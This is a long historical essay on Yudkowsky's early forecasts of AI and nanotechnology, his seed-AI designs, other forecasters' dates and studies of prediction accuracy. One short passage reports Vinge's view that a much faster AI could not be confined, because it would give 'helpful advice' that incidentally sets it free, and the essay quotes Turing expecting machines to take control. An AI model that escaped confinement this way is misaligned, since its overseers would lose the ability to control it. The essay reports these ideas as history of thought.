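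Members of the list objected within a day or so. The economist Robin Hanson replied that computing power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument for a doubling every two subjective years. Eugene Leitl disputed Yudkowsky's starting point, writing that computing power was not doubling steadily even then, because chips were hardly getting faster at fetching data from memory.

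Hanson's demand for more detail matters because some parts of chipmaking do not speed up when the designers think faster. If each new generation of chips takes three months to manufacture, whoever designs it, then no doubling can take less than three months. The intervals between doublings no longer add up to a finite time, so the speed never becomes infinite. It could still grow up to sixteenfold a year, provided that the designers keep finding improvements.

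### A date from hardware alone

To get a date from this argument, Yudkowsky also had to estimate when computers would match the brain. He did so in *Nanotechnology* (Yudkowsky, 1996), a November 28 email to someone Fortune magazine had interviewed about nanotechnology. He put the brain at 10¹⁷ operations a second and the computers of the day at 10¹². Closing that 100,000-fold gap takes about 16.6 doublings (log₂ 100,000). At the email's rate of one doubling every 18 months, computers would match the brain after 25 years, in late 2021. The shrinking intervals then add another three years, which gives his answer of "approximately 2025".

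The result is sensitive to the inputs. With the two-year doubling time he used in the essay, the same figures for brains and computers put the Singularity in 2034.

The essay itself gave the date as 2021. Its opening lines, which Papworth (2005) copied onto her blog in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, include the words "the numbers match in: 2021", followed by Yudkowsky's remark that he would like to do it sooner. Chalmers treats 2021 as a prediction from 1996, but it may be a later one. A reader commented under *timeline of major eliezer yudkowsky publications*, a list on LessWrong, that the earliest copy of the essay he could find dated from 2000.

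Yudkowsky wrote in the 1996 email that human history "ends in less than thirty years". The thirty years ran out on November 28, 2026. A few lines later, he hedged by calling his own arguments "totally implausible". He wrote that they were too optimistic because a dish of bacteria does not outweigh the world in four days, and too pessimistic because bacteria can't think. He meant that growth normally runs into limits but that intelligent beings might find ways around them.

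The fastest supercomputers reached 10¹⁷ operations a second between 2016 and 2018, at least three years earlier than Yudkowsky's figures implied. Speed alone did not make them match human researchers, as Hanson had warned. Chalmers made a similar criticism in 2010, writing that software was the main bottleneck in AI and that hardware trends were therefore a poor guide.

By then Yudkowsky had marked the essay as obsolete and no longer endorsed its estimate or the reasoning behind it. In July 2001 he had already complained on the list that people were confusing graphs that shoot up to infinity with the real meaning of "Singularity", which he said was the rise of minds smarter than ours and the resulting breakdown of our predictions. Years later he told Horgan that nobody can time AI with Moore's law, a method he had once used himself.

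### Nanotechnology as the deadline

Yudkowsky wanted superhuman AI early because he feared that nanotechnology would come first. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* quotes his reasons for expecting nanotechnology "no later than 2010". He argued that laboratories could already make any DNA sequence and turn it into a protein, and that others could place single atoms with fine probes and had recently used the probes to form chemical bonds. He thought that just 100 kilobytes of information from the future could specify a protein that would build a device, which would then deliver the whole technology overnight.

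Yudkowsky also knew of later estimates. He remembered a graph of the smallest objects that people could manipulate, which reached the size of an atom in about 2035, but he disregarded it because it predated the latest instruments. He believed that Eric Drexler, the engineer who had popularized the idea of nanotechnology, was saying 2013. Yudkowsky's own guess was 2010. Nobody had built such machines by December 2026.

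*Major Technologies*, a post from January 1999, suggests that Yudkowsky was less sure than the essay makes him sound. In it, he called nanotechnology a wild card that might "stay unplayed or enter the game at any time" (Yudkowsky, 1999). He was much firmer about what would follow if it arrived. He wrote that its first uses would be destructive, and that the most likely end for humanity was "grey goo", a mass of self-copying machines that consumes everything on Earth, or a nuclear war started over the threat of nanotechnology.

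When another member, Billy Brown, doubted this, Yudkowsky replied the same day that a country could develop nanotechnology with less visible preparation than nuclear weapons need, and would gain more by striking first. Deterrence would therefore fail, he argued, and nuclear powers that felt threatened might attack before a rival was ready. He hoped humanity would escape through a "quick kill", by which he meant building a superhuman AI before any of this happened. Yudkowsky, then 19, wrote that he would not ask for more time because Zyvex, a nanotechnology company, would not wait.

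In the same exchange he predicted that collaborative filtering, which recommends things to people based on what similar people liked, would be the next invention as important as the computer. He also expected "neurohackers" to find ways of raising people's mental energy, which would lead to religious riots and bans by most governments, perhaps within 15 years. Recommendation software now chooses much of what people see online, so he was right that it would matter, but he went too far in ranking it with the computer. Nothing like the neurohacking riots has happened.

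### Forecasts, wishes and a target

Yudkowsky's dates for AI varied a good deal during 1999. In January he wrote that everything would be over, one way or the other, by "2025, 2005 min, 2040 max". In June he accepted an estimate of 2040 for copying a human mind into a computer and expected AI about a decade earlier. He marked the 2040 date "CRNS", for "current rate, no Singularity", meaning it assumed ordinary progress. On September 1, the day he dismissed Deep Blue as brute force, he gave 2020 as the date by which AI researchers would "think their way out of a cardboard box" if he was not running things. He added that he would like to have it done by 2005.

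Yudkowsky's September message contains a forecast about other people's work and a wish about his own. Yudkowsky (1999) separated forecasts from goals more carefully in *The Plan to Singularity*, a book-length plan that he revised until April 2001. He wrote that he was describing how to change the future, not projecting it. He set the target at 2010, preferably 2005, and said this was "not the most likely date" but the probable deadline for getting ahead of more destructive technologies. He thought it equally possible that AI and nanotechnology would both advance at a more relaxed pace.

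A critic who cites this document's 2010 target as a failed forecast is therefore misreading it. Yudkowsky expected an institute to start with one or two full-time developers and grow to a couple of dozen people once it found a major sponsor, and he warned that this might not be enough to meet a target of 2005 or 2010. But the target depended on his forecast for nanotechnology, which did fail. If he had expected nanotechnology in 2035, as the graph suggested, he would have had little reason to choose 2010.

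About a year later, Yudkowsky was treating the target as something close to an expectation. *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* quotes his 2001 statement that his team's final-stage AI would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". This forecast was wrong even at the far end of its range. If he meant that he was 90 percent sure of the range, his Brier score is 0.81.

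| Written | Statement | Kind | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1996 | Singularity in about 2025 | Forecast | Did not happen |
| By 2001 | Singularity in 2021 | Forecast | Did not happen |
| By 2001 | Nanotechnology no later than 2010 | Forecast | Did not happen |
| January 1999 | Singularity or extinction by 2025, at the latest 2040 | Forecast with a range | Central date missed, range still open |
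| June 1999 | AI about a decade before 2040 | Offhand forecast | Still open |
| September 1999 | Other researchers succeed by 2020 | Forecast | Too vague to score |
| September 1999 | Finished by 2005 | Wish | Not met |
| 1999 to 2000 | Finished by 2010, preferably 2005 | Target | Missed |
| 2001 | His team's AI surpasses people between 2005 and 2020 | Forecast | Did not happen |

Yudkowsky's hardware dates of 2021 and 2025 were closer than his 2001 estimate of 2008 or 2010 to the years when AI systems became able to hold a conversation and write useful programs. He made the 2001 estimate after working on his own design for several years, which seems to have made him more confident but not more accurate.

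The institute's public wording later became much looser and would fit almost any date within a century. A blog post, *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004), quotes it as expecting that humanity would be able to create smarter-than-human intelligence "in the next few years or decades".

### How the seed AI was supposed to work

Yudkowsky called the machine he wanted to build a seed AI. It would begin less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself. Each redesign would make it better at making the next one, until it passed human ability. To start the process, people would have to write a program that understood its own code well enough to improve it.

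His model was Eurisko, a program that the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. Eurisko used heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "if a change helps a little, try more of it". It could also apply these rules to the rules themselves to discover new ones. Lenat used it to design fleets for a war game called Traveller, and it helped him win the national tournament in 1981 and 1982. Yudkowsky thought that no existing program came closer to a seed AI, and he ranked it above every other AI. He was impressed that it had done things no person had done in fields as different as games and chip design. He thought that matching it would be enough for the first stages of his plan.

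He called his own architecture Aicore. Programmers would write a separate module, or "domdule", for each subject the AI had to deal with. Suppose a company wanted an AI to watch its cash flow. According to the plan, the module would need four abilities:

- Represent: hold a model of the payments, accounts and dates.
- Notice: detect simple facts, for example that two payments are alike or that one is late.
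- Understand: connect those facts with causes and goals, so that the late payment counts as a problem because wages are due.
- Invent: start from a goal, such as never running out of cash, and design a schedule that meets it.

General modules for causes, goals and analogies would work with every subject module. An AI that had learned to spot anomalies elsewhere could, after some experience, spot them in the accounts. In the first version, which Yudkowsky named Chrystalyn, programmers would hand-code the functions for noticing things.

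Yudkowsky wanted the first important module to deal with source code. People have a part of the brain for vision but none for programming, so he compared a human programmer to a blind painter who has to place each dot separately. An AI with a "codic cortex" would see a program as a whole. It would begin as an intelligent debugger and gradually become part of how programmers wrote software. Companies would pay for it because it cut their costs, and their money would create an AI industry. Every improvement in the AI's understanding of code would bring it closer to rewriting itself.

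The plan also included a new programming language, Flare. It would represent programs, data and the state of a running program in XML, a text format that labels each piece of information. Anyone, including the program itself, could then attach a note to any part of them. Yudkowsky thought that people reason by noting arbitrary facts about things, and that a self-examining AI would need to do the same.

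He had worked backwards, first designing the seed AI in "Coding a Transhuman AI" (1998) and then asking what tools would lead up to it. Before dawn on April 28, 1999, he noticed a path from Flare to a compiler that could improve itself, and from there to the Singularity. (A compiler translates a programmer's instructions into a form the machine can run.) He planned to run the final stage on rented supercomputers.

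In the plan, Yudkowsky also proposed to oppose or evade government regulation of AI. He wanted the project to be ready to move to Australia or China, or to go underground with anonymous contributors. He now campaigns for the kind of ban he was then preparing to evade.

### What he and the institute produced

Most of this only ever existed in documents. Yudkowsky admitted in the plan that he had half a megabyte of notes on Flare but no finished design and nothing fit to publish. He accused himself of "aggravated vaporware", meaning that he was promoting software that did not exist. He called Chrystalyn "simply an idea".

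The institute did start a Flare project, and its 2001 announcement was far less modest. *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* quotes a foreword in which Yudkowsky or a colleague promised that Flare would solve problems "that cannot realistically be solved in any other language". The post calls this substantially overconfident. Flare never came into general use, and AI researchers now do most of their work in Python. Yudkowsky had chosen Python for Chrystalyn as a stopgap, because he considered anything less than the full version of Flare "a hack as far as doing AI is concerned".

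"Coding a Transhuman AI" was 200 kilobytes long when Yudkowsky (1998) described it in *SINGULARITY ANALYSIS*, and it had reached 343 kilobytes by September 1999. When Brown asked what would happen to the project if a truck hit him, Yudkowsky answered that others could probably build a sane seed AI just by referring to the document. A later version was described as "the first serious attempt" at designing an AI that could come to surpass people.

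"Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", a chapter he wrote in 2002 for an academic book, describes a mind as a stack of layers. The bottom layer is code, or neurons in a brain. Above it are the senses, concepts, thoughts, and finally deliberation, in which thoughts follow one another toward a goal. He argued that earlier AI programs had failed because their designers tried to build the upper layers without the lower ones. In his view, a program with a symbol for "cat", but no senses from which to form the concept, contains no knowledge about cats.

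He later stopped thinking the theory was useful for building an AI, though he still thought it a decent hypothesis about how human intelligence evolved. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* finds that his technical work from the first half of the 2000s has been of little clear use to AI development. According to the post, "Coding a Transhuman AI" was only skimmed and the chapter was not properly read, but the post's main evidence does not depend on a close reading. The post identifies no promising later work that builds on "Coding a Transhuman AI".

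### Simple principles, hardware and the size of the team

Yudkowsky wrote in the plan that a mind would take a tremendous amount of original and brilliant design. He rejected the idea that "a few simple reductive principles" would produce one if the computer was powerful enough, and he did not think that adding a large store of knowledge would be enough either. He suggested that researchers had believed otherwise because the field's founders had only tiny computers and chose theories that promised success on them.

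The main AI systems of 2026 contradict his view. Their developers begin with a large network of numbers, mostly set at random, and repeatedly adjust them so that the network gets better at predicting the next word in an enormous quantity of text. Further training rewards it for answers that people prefer and for solving problems correctly. The central procedure takes a few pages to write down, and most of the ability comes from applying it with large amounts of data and computing power. The same network learns to handle cash flow, source code, translation and chess notation from examples, without anyone writing a module for each.

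Yudkowsky could reply, with some justification, that none of these systems is yet the self-improving mind he envisioned, or that running such training takes thousands of clever engineering decisions. He may also have been right that a mind is complicated, since the finished network contains a vast amount of structure that researchers still struggle to understand. But he wrongly concluded that people would have to design that structure. He was perceptive about how small computers had affected earlier researchers, but he missed that they also kept people from seeing how well a simple learning method would work on a large machine.

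In 2000, Yudkowsky thought hardware mattered. He wanted to encourage software that used massive computing power, so that companies would build bigger machines, and he worried that chipmakers would run out of money for new factories if people stopped buying faster desktop computers. Something like what he wanted did happen, as sales of graphics chips to video game players paid for much of the development of the processors on which researchers later trained neural networks.

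His expectations for programming have also held up well. Writing and repairing code is now one of the main uses of AI that companies pay for, and AI developers use the same systems to work on their successors. He correctly predicted the product and the commercial motive twenty years in advance, but he was wrong about how developers would build it.

Yudkowsky took two opposite positions on the size of the effort within about a year. In the original plan, he called a true mind "simply too complex" for a single project to build with the money it could realistically raise. He therefore wanted volunteers around the world to write the core as open-source software and an industry to add the content. After he and the Atkinses founded the institute in July 2000, he wrote in a note at the top of the plan that a private research team would now design the seed AI in three stages, without open-source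 methods, and that an AI industry might be unnecessary. He attributed the change to a better understanding of seed AI, which he had set out in a second version of "Coding a Transhuman AI". The old plan could serve as a fallback if the problem proved harder than expected.

The old plan was closer to what happened, though not in every respect. Single companies did build the leading systems, and they keep most of the details secret. But they spend billions of dollars, far more than Yudkowsky could have considered realistic in 2000, and they rely on an international chip industry and open-source tools. They also train on text written by hundreds of millions of people. Yudkowsky had wanted to spread the work of supplying content "across the shoulders of a planet", and in a sense that happened, though mostly without people being asked. The idea of a small private team has held up less well, since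 no group of that size has built a general AI from its own theory on a modest budget.

### His disavowal and what it covers

Yudkowsky has told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. He has called his writing from 2002 and 2003 doubtful, and elsewhere declared everything up to the end of 2002 obsolete. These disavowals cover every dated statement in the table above. On the LessWrong list of his publications, all his writing on AI before 2006 is labeled obsolete, with the speed of the field given as the reason. Readers can learn from such disavowals not to rely on the old texts, but not which claims were false or what led him to make them.

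In the 2008 essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky writes that he kept treating the Singularity as invulnerable even after he accepted that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity. He assumed that if people survived long enough to build a superintelligence, it would be too smart to go wrong. He had argued carefully for going ahead at full speed, but came to see that even good arguments for taking a risk don't reduce it.

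He also criticises reasoning that had been central to his plan. People who want to build AI say that if they delay for the sake of safety, some less careful project will win, and he admits that he used to say this too. He thinks they can vividly imagine losing a race but not killing everyone by their own mistake. The risk of losing the race remained, however. One reader commented under the essay that making AI safe would probably take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that insisted on safety first was unlikely to finish first.

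He also concedes, more briefly, that he had not known how to build an AI. He writes that he had to learn to say "I'm not ready" and "I don't know how to do this yet", and that saying so lowers a researcher's status in a field that respects people with code to show.

The essay does not mention the claims for Flare or the estimate of 2008 or 2010, and it does not present the nanotechnology forecast as a forecast. This is partly because in 2008 the range he had given still had twelve years to run. The whole range had passed by the time *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* appeared in 2022, and the post's author knew of no public statement in which Yudkowsky had taken these misses into account. The post reads his confessions as an explanation of why he was slow to worry about AI. In them he does not ask why he had expected powerful technologies so soon, or why he had thought so highly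 of his own designs. The post led people to argue about several questions, including whether anyone should hold a teenager's errors against him at all.

The same post quotes a recruiting page, online by 2005, on which Yudkowsky told would-be programmers that he now had a considerably deeper theory than the one in "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence". He wrote that this would save time and might let the project manage with fewer people, as long as they were brilliant. He had given up the rush to build AI before it was safe after his change of heart in 2002, but he still expected that a handful of people with the right theory could build it, and he defended that view against Hanson in 2008.

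## Other early forecasts of superhuman AI, 1965 to 2014

When Yudkowsky first put a date on superhuman AI in 1996, others had been doing so for three decades. In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He expected it to start an "intelligence explosion", the idea that caught Yudkowsky's interest in 1996. Also in 1965, Herbert Simon, whose forecast of a computer chess champion was about to fail, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

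In his 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, the roboticist Hans Moravec proposed a route to human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade". Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the word "Singularity", expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years (*The Coming Technological Singularity*, 1993). In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom outlined a case for superhuman AI by about 2033. Kurzweil predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, cite this as a forecast that can be checked without rewording.

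Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, drew a probability curve for when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. According to Aigazine's *AGI probability forecast from 2009 points to 2028 timeline*, the curve peaked near 2025 and had an expected value of about 2028. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved* reports that he gave even odds of AGI by 2028 in a 2011 blog post.

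| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Stated probability | Method | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon | 1965 | Machines can do any human work within twenty years | None | Judgment | Did not happen |
| I. J. Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century | "More probable than not" | Judgment | Did not happen |
| Hans Moravec | 1978 | Human equivalence perhaps in the next decade | "Perhaps" | Brain and hardware comparison | Did not happen |
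| Hans Moravec | 1988 | A $10,000 computer matches the brain by about 2020 or 2030 | None | Brain and hardware comparison | Computers reached his figure before 2020 |
| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | Superhuman intelligence within thirty years | "Surprised" if before 2005 or after 2030 | Hardware trend | Thirty years have passed, range still open |
| Hans Moravec | 1998 | Cheap machines match the brain in the 2020s | None | Brain and hardware comparison | Computers have about reached his figure |
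| Nick Bostrom | 1998 | A case for superhuman AI by about 2033 | Under 50%, added in 2008 | Brain and hardware comparison, plus neuroscience | Still open |
| Ray Kurzweil | 1999 | A computer passes the Turing test by 2029 | None | Exponential trends | Still open, and depends on how strict the test is |
| Shane Legg | 2009 to 2011 | Human-level AI by 2028 | 50% | Probability curve | Still open |

The three oldest forecasts failed, and the only two that have come true were about hardware. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the previous thirty years, so Vinge added a specific range of dates to his forecast, which runs through the end of 2030.

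Legg still gives even odds that an agent able to do the cognitive tasks most people typically do will exist by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He expects AI that covers the full range of human thought, including new scientific theories, three to six years after that. His even-odds forecast for 2028 will have a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not such an agent exists by then.

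### Who gave warnings

Turing had raised the danger before any of these writers gave a date. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early arguments, quotes him as writing in 1951 that we should at some stage "expect the machines to take control". Good called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He also said that human survival depends on building such a machine early (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good's*), which is close to the view Yudkowsky held in 1999.

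Vinge was more worried and listed human extinction among the possible outcomes. He thought nobody could confine a much faster mind, because over years of its own time it would think of "helpful advice" that incidentally set it free. He also thought a legal ban would only ensure that somebody else built the machine first. Bostrom wrote that people would probably create superintelligence even without a guarantee that it would not harm them. Moravec looked forward to machines overtaking people and suggested that people adapt, while Kurzweil imagined people merging with machines.

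Simon, by contrast, was writing about automation and management, and did not warn that machines might threaten human survival. His deadline was 1985, fifteen years before Good's, so this single comparison does not support the idea that people who feared AI set earlier dates than people who didn't.

### From the retina to a date

Most of the later dates depend on the method Yudkowsky used in his 1996 email, which compares the brain with the growth of computing power. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and robot vision programs already did similar work. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second, and a program needed about 100 instructions for each detection.

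Retina = 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec multiplied by that number.

Brain = 10⁹ × 100,000 = 10¹⁴ instructions a second

The last step is to count the doublings, as Yudkowsky had done. Moravec put a personal computer of 1997 at just over 10⁸ instructions a second, too slow by a factor of about a million, or 20 doublings. If speed doubles every year, as he thought it was then doing, computers close the gap in 2017. If it doubles every 18 months they close it in 2027, and if every two years, in 2037. Moravec settled on the 2020s.

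Even a large error in the estimate of the brain's computing power moves the forecast date relatively little. If the brain does 1,000 times as much computing as Moravec thought, computers need only ten more doublings, or 15 years at 18 months each. Bostrom made use of this by working from two estimates, Moravec's 10¹⁴ and an upper figure of 10¹⁷ that he got by counting signals between neurons. He calculated that the fastest supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024.

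Moravec also used Deep Blue to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. A chess program on an ordinary computer spent about 16,000 instructions on each position, and he put Deep Blue's speed at 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer would therefore have needed to run about 3 × 10¹² instructions a second to match it, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Since Deep Blue roughly equalled Kasparov, Moravec supposed that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and said that this supported the estimate.

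This is weak support, because Moravec had no separate measurement of how efficiently Kasparov used his brain and could have called a tenth or a hundredth plausible too. The average speed that Deep Blue's designers later reported, 126 million positions a second, would make the fraction about a fiftieth. Later programs also played better chess with much less computing, so Deep Blue's speed did not measure how much computing good chess requires.

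### What the method got right and wrong

The hardware forecasts were largely right. By the mid-2020s a good graphics card for a home computer could do roughly 10¹⁴ simple operations a second, though only in the repetitive arithmetic that graphics and neural networks need. Moravec was also right to blame AI's slow progress partly on weak computers. He calculated that from 1960 to 1990 the computers available to AI programs stayed at about a million instructions a second, while computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful. He expected programs to learn more from examples as computers became more powerful. He wrote that big computers "at the factory" would process large training sets under human supervision, and that the makers would copy the results into many smaller machines. AI companies now work in much the same way.

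In a postscript of October 2005, Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, but that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. Vinge had warned of such a delay in 1993, because he thought developing the software would take many false starts. He expected self-aware machines to arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain.

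Bostrom thought the software would need advances of its own, and made a "wild guess" that by 2012 neuroscientists would know enough about how the brain learns for programmers to imitate it. Neural networks began to overtake other methods at recognising images in 2012, but their designers trained them with backpropagation, which works back from a network's errors to adjust its connections. Bostrom had thought that backpropagation would not scale well to large networks. He was right about learning from the bottom up and close on the date, but wrong that the method would come from neuroscience.

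Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that in 1974 he put the brain at 10¹² operations a second and thought a project on the scale of the Apollo moon programme could match it in about ten years. He raised his estimate to 10¹³ by the mid-1980s and 10¹⁴ by the late 1990s, and the expected date moved from the mid-1980s to about 2030. Part of the delay arose because nobody funded the giant project, so he began asking when a cheap computer would be powerful enough. His adviser, John McCarthy, had instead thought that existing computers were already fast enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins.

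Robin Hanson questioned the link between hardware and progress in an exchange published with Moravec's paper (Hanson and Moravec 1998). He wrote that if progress depended on the speed of the typical researcher's computer, one could speed it up by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. He meant this as a test of the argument, but AI companies later did something similar to the first part by concentrating enormous computing power in a few projects.

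Armstrong and Sotala criticise "Moore's law hence AI" forecasts on similar grounds. They distinguish "grind", the steady application of work and money, from "insight", an unexpected new idea. People can often predict how long grind will take, so a forecast from hardware alone works only if the forecaster shows that no insight is needed, which most don't do. Their example of a problem that needs insight is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and they ask how anyone could estimate when somebody will prove it.

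### Studies of the record

Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Sotala, of Yudkowsky's institute, carried out their study in 2012. Two researchers at Yudkowsky's institute had searched the literature published since 1950 and collected 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of those dates to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range. Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 of the 95 predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert.

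The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between forecasts were common. AI was 16 to 25 years away in 21 of the expert predictions (34 percent) and 13 of the non-expert ones (39 percent). If the dates were spread evenly over the next fifty years, any ten-year window would contain 20 percent of them, so there is some clustering, though Armstrong and Sotala called it weak evidence of a preference for that range. The 15 forecasts that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the theory fit the data poorly.

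A follow-up paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), repeated these findings and added case studies. In one, nine volunteers judged 172 statements that Kurzweil had made in 1999 about 2009, counting a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. They rated 42 percent true or weakly true, which Armstrong and colleagues thought impressive for such specific claims. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned had scored him at 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that his model of computing trends deserved more trust than his own judgment.

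They also compared the founders of AI with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. In 1955 a group that included Shannon expected ten people to make significant progress on language, abstraction or self-improvement in one summer. Ten years later, Dreyfus argued that the field kept mistaking early successes for steady progress. The founders had far better credentials, but Dreyfus was closer to the truth for the next few decades. However, he went too far in suggesting that computers might be near their limit.

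Armstrong and Sotala's finding that experts do no better than other people rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the public data contained no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", meaning an expert's unexplained opinion. They agreed that this was an error. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong then recalculated the figures for four groups.

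| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ a good deal, although each is small. The differences do not show that any group is more accurate. People who expect general AI soon are more likely to choose to work on it, so their optimism may have come before their expertise.

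The research group AI Impacts, where Grace worked, also cleaned the data, removing duplicates, survey results and some entries that were not about general AI. It added other entries, for a total of 65 predictions (AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*). Forecasters' ages barely correlated with how far away they thought AI was (−0.017), which confirmed the finding about death. Survey respondents gave dates about a decade later than similar people gave in public, presumably because people with exciting views are more eager to publish them.

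Armstrong and Sotala thought the failed forecasts' resemblance to the rest suggested that recent forecasts contained the same errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* objects that the failures are a biased sample. Suppose one person in 1990 predicts AI in ten years and another predicts it in forty. By 2012 only the first forecast can have failed, however poor the second was, so a list of failures contains too many short forecasts. It can also be rational to keep predicting that AI is twenty years away. Someone waiting for a radioactive atom to decay should expect the same further wait each day until it decays.

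Six public forecasts from before 1980 all put AI less than thirty years ahead. But when the British researcher Donald Michie surveyed 63 of his colleagues in the early 1970s, the median answer was fifty years. That figure is rough because the questionnaire seems to have had no option between twenty and fifty. It still suggests that the public forecasts were more optimistic than the field as a whole.

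### Were Yudkowsky's dates unusual?

Yudkowsky's 1996 date of about 2025 was normal for his circle. It fell within Vinge's range and Moravec's decade, and he used the same figure for the brain's computing power that Bostrom soon took as an upper limit. They also read one another's work, and Bostrom announced Moravec's paper to the Extropians list in March 1998 (Bostrom (1998), in *ANNOUNCEMENT*). AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* and its dataset give a median date of 2031 for human-level AI among eight futurists who made forecasts before 2000. Yudkowsky's dates of 2021 and 2025 were six to ten years earlier, and he was predicting something more advanced than human-level AI.

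Yudkowsky's circle was optimistic. For forecasts made since 2000, AI Impacts found a median forecast of 2033 among researchers working on general AI and 2051 among other AI researchers. The agreement within the circle is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Vinge, Bostrom and Kurzweil all relied on the same growth in computing power, and Vinge and Bostrom both used Moravec's estimates of the brain's computing power.

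Yudkowsky's 2001 estimate of 2008 or 2010 was unusually early, only seven to nine years ahead and about two decades before the futurists' median. Others in the circle had not ruled out such an early date. Vinge would have been surprised only by one before 2005, and Bostrom thought supercomputers might match the brain by 2004. But Bostrom allowed up to another ten years before AI researchers had machines that powerful, and neither he nor Vinge called 2008 or 2010 the likely date. Yudkowsky's 1996 forecast was wrong largely because of a method he shared with older and better-known writers, while his 2001 estimate depended on his confidence in his own design.

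## Chess in Yudkowsky's theory of intelligence, 2008 to 2013, and later tests

In 2008, nine years after dismissing Deep Blue as brute force, Yudkowsky used chess to explain what he meant by intelligence. He was writing on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with Robin Hanson. In 2013 he used chess again, as evidence of how much a machine gains from faster hardware or better software. He set no date for superhuman AI in these writings, but he made claims about ability that later chess programs help to test.

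### Predicting the win without the moves

Yudkowsky begins *Belief in Intelligence* by asking what he expects to see when he believes that Kasparov is a better chess player than an ordinary grandmaster, whom he calls Mr. G. He plays too badly to tell the two apart. If he had to guess either man's next move, he would look for the best move he could find, so his guess would be the same for both.

His answer is that the belief is about how the game ends. He expects the final position to be a win for Kasparov, and the more strongly he expects it, the better he thinks Kasparov is. Elo ratings put numbers on this. With Kasparov at 2,800, the Elo formula for the expected score gives these results against three imaginary opponents, where *d* is again his rating minus theirs:

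| Opponent | Rating | *d* | Kasparov's expected score per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. G | 2,600 | 200 | 0.76 |
| A master | 2,300 | 500 | 0.95 |
| A club player | 1,600 | 1,200 | 0.999 |

A draw counts as half a point, so 0.76 could mean that Kasparov wins 60 percent of his games against Mr. G, draws 32 percent and loses 8 percent. Someone who knows nothing about the players might give each result one chance in three, for a logarithmic score of 1.10 whatever happens (lower is better). Someone who knows the true percentages averages 0.87, even if they can't predict a single move.

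Yudkowsky compares this to a friend driving him to the airport in a strange city. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is confident that they will arrive. He only needs to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, knows the city and drives competently. Similarly, he can predict the result in chess because he knows what Kasparov is trying to do.

In *Expected Creative Surprises*, another essay from the same month, Yudkowsky writes that the more a stronger player's move surprises him, the more confident he becomes that he will lose. He contrasts such a player with a machine that imitates Kasparov by choosing among the legal moves at random, weighting each by how likely Yudkowsky thinks Kasparov is to play it. Even if Yudkowsky's probabilities were perfectly calibrated, the machine would play far worse than Kasparov, because it would sometimes choose a terrible move that Yudkowsky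 had not quite ruled out. If it blundered on 2 percent of its moves, it would have a 55 percent chance of at least one blunder in 40 moves (1 − 0.98⁴⁰).

Two commenters raised good objections. One pointed out that an opponent who moves at random is also surprising, and each surprise should make you more confident of winning. Surprise is therefore a sign of strength only if you already have reason to think the opponent is strong. The other asked what would happen if Kasparov supplied the machine's probabilities. The machine would then be very strong, so its weakness came mostly from Yudkowsky's ignorance of chess and less from chance.

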